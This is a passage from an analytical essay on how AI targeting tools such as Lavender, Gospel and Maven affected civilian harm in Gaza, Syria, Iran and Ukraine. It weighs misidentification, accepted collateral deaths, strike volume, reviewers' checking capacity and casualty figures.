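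Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools used in Gaza, including these three, and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their analysis of Lavender, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak argue that the system violates international humanitarian law. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in The National (2024) against jumping to conclusions about the software. He said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning.

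### Wrong names, accepted deaths and volume

Omand's distinction matters because better software would correct only some of the causes of harm in Gaza. A wrong name is a misidentification, and so is a strike on the right man's house when he is not there (a misassociation). Such strikes were apparently common. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’*, an article about their documentary film, that in many cases the target turned out to be absent.

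When officers expect a strike on a fighter to kill his wife and children and approve it anyway, the harm is anticipated, not mistaken. This can happen even if the software identified the man correctly and the analyst was calm. More strikes increase both kinds of harm, because each one can hit the wrong man or kill the intended target's family.

To see how much each factor can matter, suppose an air force bombs 1,000 suspected fighters at home. A tenth of the names are wrong, and each strike kills the named man and four bystanders.

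| Policy | Strikes | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 4,100 |
| No wrong names | 900 | 3,600 |
| One bystander killed per strike instead of four | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Half as many strikes | 500 | 2,050 |
| No wrong names, but 2,000 strikes | 2,000 | 8,000 |

A perfect target list would prevent only 500 of the 4,100 deaths, because most of the dead were never listed as targets. Waiting to strike until the targeted men had left home could prevent 3,000. If commanders responded to the perfect list by doubling the number of strikes from 1,000 to 2,000, deaths would almost double.

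### Civilian deaths as policy

The film takes its title from the Hebrew military abbreviation for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One described hundreds of cases in which he knew from sounds such as a television or a crying baby that a family was at home, and cleared the strike anyway. Asked why, he answered, "You understand that the objective is to destroy."

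Abraham and Szor conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional and note that a UN commission and leading human rights groups have called it genocide, which Israel denies. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* objects that armies calculate collateral damage in order to limit it, and that the law requires them to consider it. It adds that Abraham's own sources described strikes as "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

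The objection is correct but incomplete. A commander who sees an estimate of 15 civilian deaths may cancel the strike, or may go ahead because the estimate is under the limit. Much therefore depends on what the limit was, how often it stopped a strike, and whether the expected military gain justified so many deaths. Killing 15 civilians to reach one junior fighter is very hard to defend as proportionate. If the aim was to kill the civilians, as the officer's answer suggests, the strikes were deliberate attacks on civilians, and no proportionality calculation could make them lawful.

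The estimates were also crude. Abraham's sources said that software often estimated how many people were in a house from the number who usually lived there and the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If ten people normally lived there and half the neighbourhood had gone, it counted five. But families tend to leave or stay together. If one of two such houses still held ten people and the other was empty, the estimate would be right on average, but a commander who bombed the full house would kill twice as many people as he had approved.

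No one has to be angry to apply such a limit, although anger may have affected the people who set it. One of the soldiers, quoted in the London Review of Books, trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving comrade and said that "the machine did it coldly". In the Guardian's fuller quotation, he added that this made it easier. The software did roughly what Arkin hoped for, because people who had just lost friends no longer chose the names. But the officers still approved attacks on families, and the impersonal procedure apparently made that easier.

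### The shortage of targets

In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) makes the strongest argument that volume drove the harm. The newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth reported that about 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. According to the report, when Netanyahu heard that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, he replied that he did not care about targets and said, "Bring down buildings."

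By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported more than 22,000 by mid-December. The first 1,500 strikes came at about 750 a day, faster than the later average of about 410. The army could therefore bomb quickly using targets it had prepared before the war. Software would have mattered most once those targets ran low, because it could produce new ones as fast as aircraft could attack them.

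Ben Daniel goes too far in arguing that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. Air forces destroyed whole cities in the Second World War without it, and Netanyahu's reported answer suggests that he would have accepted bombing without target files. Ben Daniel is more persuasive on procedure. The army's lawyers and commanders worked with individual targets, and software let them approve thousands of strikes without abandoning that system. The legal rule of proportionality also applies to each attack separately, so a commander can judge each of 10,000 strikes acceptable without anyone having to decide whether the total harm is acceptable.

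### The leaked casualty data

Figures published in 2025 give a rough idea of the result. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that a classified Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May of that year. Gaza's Health Ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths, so named fighters made up about 17 per cent of the total. The Israeli military told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect but did not say which.

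The other 83 per cent may not all have been civilians, because the army cannot name every fighter it kills. But the ministry's count left out many people still under the rubble, and the database may include men the army wrongly listed as fighters. If a tenth of the 8,900 were civilians, that would add about 900 to the roughly 44,000 dead who were not on the list. Wrongly listed men would account for only about 2 per cent of the civilian dead, though the strikes on them would also have killed relatives and neighbours.

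Israeli officials routinely disputed the Gaza health ministry's death counts during the fighting, but in January 2026 they reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000. By February the ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. These totals cover the whole war, including ground fighting and artillery, so they do not show how many people died in strikes that Gospel or Lavender had suggested.

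### Maven and the car at Barisha

Maven, the American counterpart to these systems, has been in use for longer. US forces began using its computer vision in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. According to Shabibi, Google helped develop the system but withdrew in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir took over. The present Maven Smart System displays information from drones, satellites, radar and text on one screen. It can detect possible threats, track targets and analyse people's usual movements ("patterns of life"). In under nine years, Maven has grown from an experiment in a few war zones into a tool with more than 100,000 users.

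Shabibi describes one of the few strikes in which outsiders know what Maven contributed. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. Most of their surveillance focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press. Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm.

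The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. The claim that Maven found the vehicle comes from Manson's book.

If the men were farm workers, as Barakat says, this was a misperception, but the software had correctly detected a vehicle near the raid. Somebody then had to work out who was in it. In a test of Maven's accuracy, Barisha would count as a correct detection, and probably as an impressive one, since the software detected what people had missed. Without it, the men might have driven home unnoticed, but a car full of ISIS fighters might also have got through, which is why a commander wants such a system.

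At Barisha, an alert that read "unidentified vehicle" could have led to either an attack or a search for more information. The commander's orders and his fear for the troops nearby probably influenced that choice more than the quality of the image did.

### Checking hundreds of targets a day

The commander at Barisha was dealing with one vehicle during one raid. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces using Maven and other AI tools hit about 460 targets a day for the first 12 days, slightly more than Israel's average of about 430 a day in the first 35 days in Gaza. Similar numbers of strikes create a similar amount of checking, but they do not imply similar numbers of deaths, because much of Iran is far less crowded than Gaza and many of the targets were military sites.

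This concern was behind the warning about human approval that Oliverio reported from the congressional hearing of 16 September 2026. A person can approve a target by reading the screen, but verifying it requires information from another source, such as a recent photograph, a local business listing or a colleague who knows the area. The staff who approved the strike on the school in Minab needed such a source.

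Armies can spend more time checking targets than they often do. At an hour per target, checking 460 targets a day would take about 58 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Spending an hour on each of Lavender's 37,000 names would take 100 analysts about 46 days. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check the whole list in 26 working days. A rich army can staff the slower method, particularly for targets it has had on file for years.

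But armies buy such software partly to save staff. A team of 20 was enough in exercises with Maven. If a team that size had to handle 460 targets a day on 12-hour shifts, each target would get about half an hour of one person's time, and only if the team did nothing else. How Central Command staffed the war with Iran is not public, so this calculation is hypothetical, but it shows that an army using software to produce more targets with fewer people can lose the capacity to check them.

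Haste makes analysts less likely to catch mistakes, whether the software's or the army's own. An analyst with an hour might notice that a suspected fighter is a policeman, or that a naval building has a playground. With 20 seconds or three minutes, as in Airwars's fictional strike, an analyst will mostly confirm what is already in the file.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

In Ukraine, both sides have fitted some small attack drones with software that keeps following a target after the operator has selected it. Jamming often cuts the link to the operator just before impact, and the software lets the drone complete the attack. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Ukrainian military intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can search for and select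 targets by itself.

In the first type of drone, a person still chooses the target, so the software should not increase the number of wrong choices. It may reduce some harm, because without it a drone that loses its signal over a town can crash into anything. But if a child appears a second after the link fails, the operator can't call the drone back. The software may also lose track of a truck behind a tree and follow the car that comes out on the other side, a misassociation much like the one with the baker's van in the tunnel.

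No one has a reliable count of civilians killed by such drones. An investigator who finds fragments and a burnt car usually cannot tell whether a person or a program was steering in the last few seconds. The attacks on civilians around Kherson are better documented, and people steered those drones by live video.

### The evidence that AI has spared civilians

Defenders of these systems argue that faster and more complete information protects civilians. The cyber intelligence expert Matías Rott told the Jerusalem Post that software can model an attack on a building from several directions. A bomb that arrives from one side may damage the house next door, while from the other side the blast may go into open ground. CNA argues that machine learning could improve collateral damage estimates with better information about how civilians in an area normally move, and could also predict indirect harm,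 such as the effects of damaging infrastructure that civilians need.

These are sensible uses. In a statement to the Washington Post, reprinted in the NZ Herald, the Israeli military said its tools had already "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. A researcher quoted in the same article thought that Israel had lowered its standards for acceptable civilian casualties, and that this, together with the systems' speed and questionable accuracy, had raised the death toll.

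The available totals fit the researcher's view better. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 11,000 deaths when the army announced its 15,000th target in November 2023, or about 0.7 per target. UN investigators counted 2,251 Palestinian deaths in the 2014 war, when Israel attacked roughly 5,300 to 6,200 targets, or about 0.4 per target. The comparison is rough because both death counts include fighters and people killed by ground forces. The tools may also have prevented deaths that looser rules would have caused, but if they reduced the harm from each strike, other changes increased it by more.

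Israel has better data than this. It says it estimates collateral damage before every strike, so it could compare those estimates with actual deaths, and then compare strikes that used the software with strikes that did not. CNA recommends a similar comparison for autonomous weapons, to test whether they hit the wrong people less often than other weapons. If they did, it argues, using them might count as one of the feasible precautions the law requires. Neither Israel nor the United States has published such a comparison.
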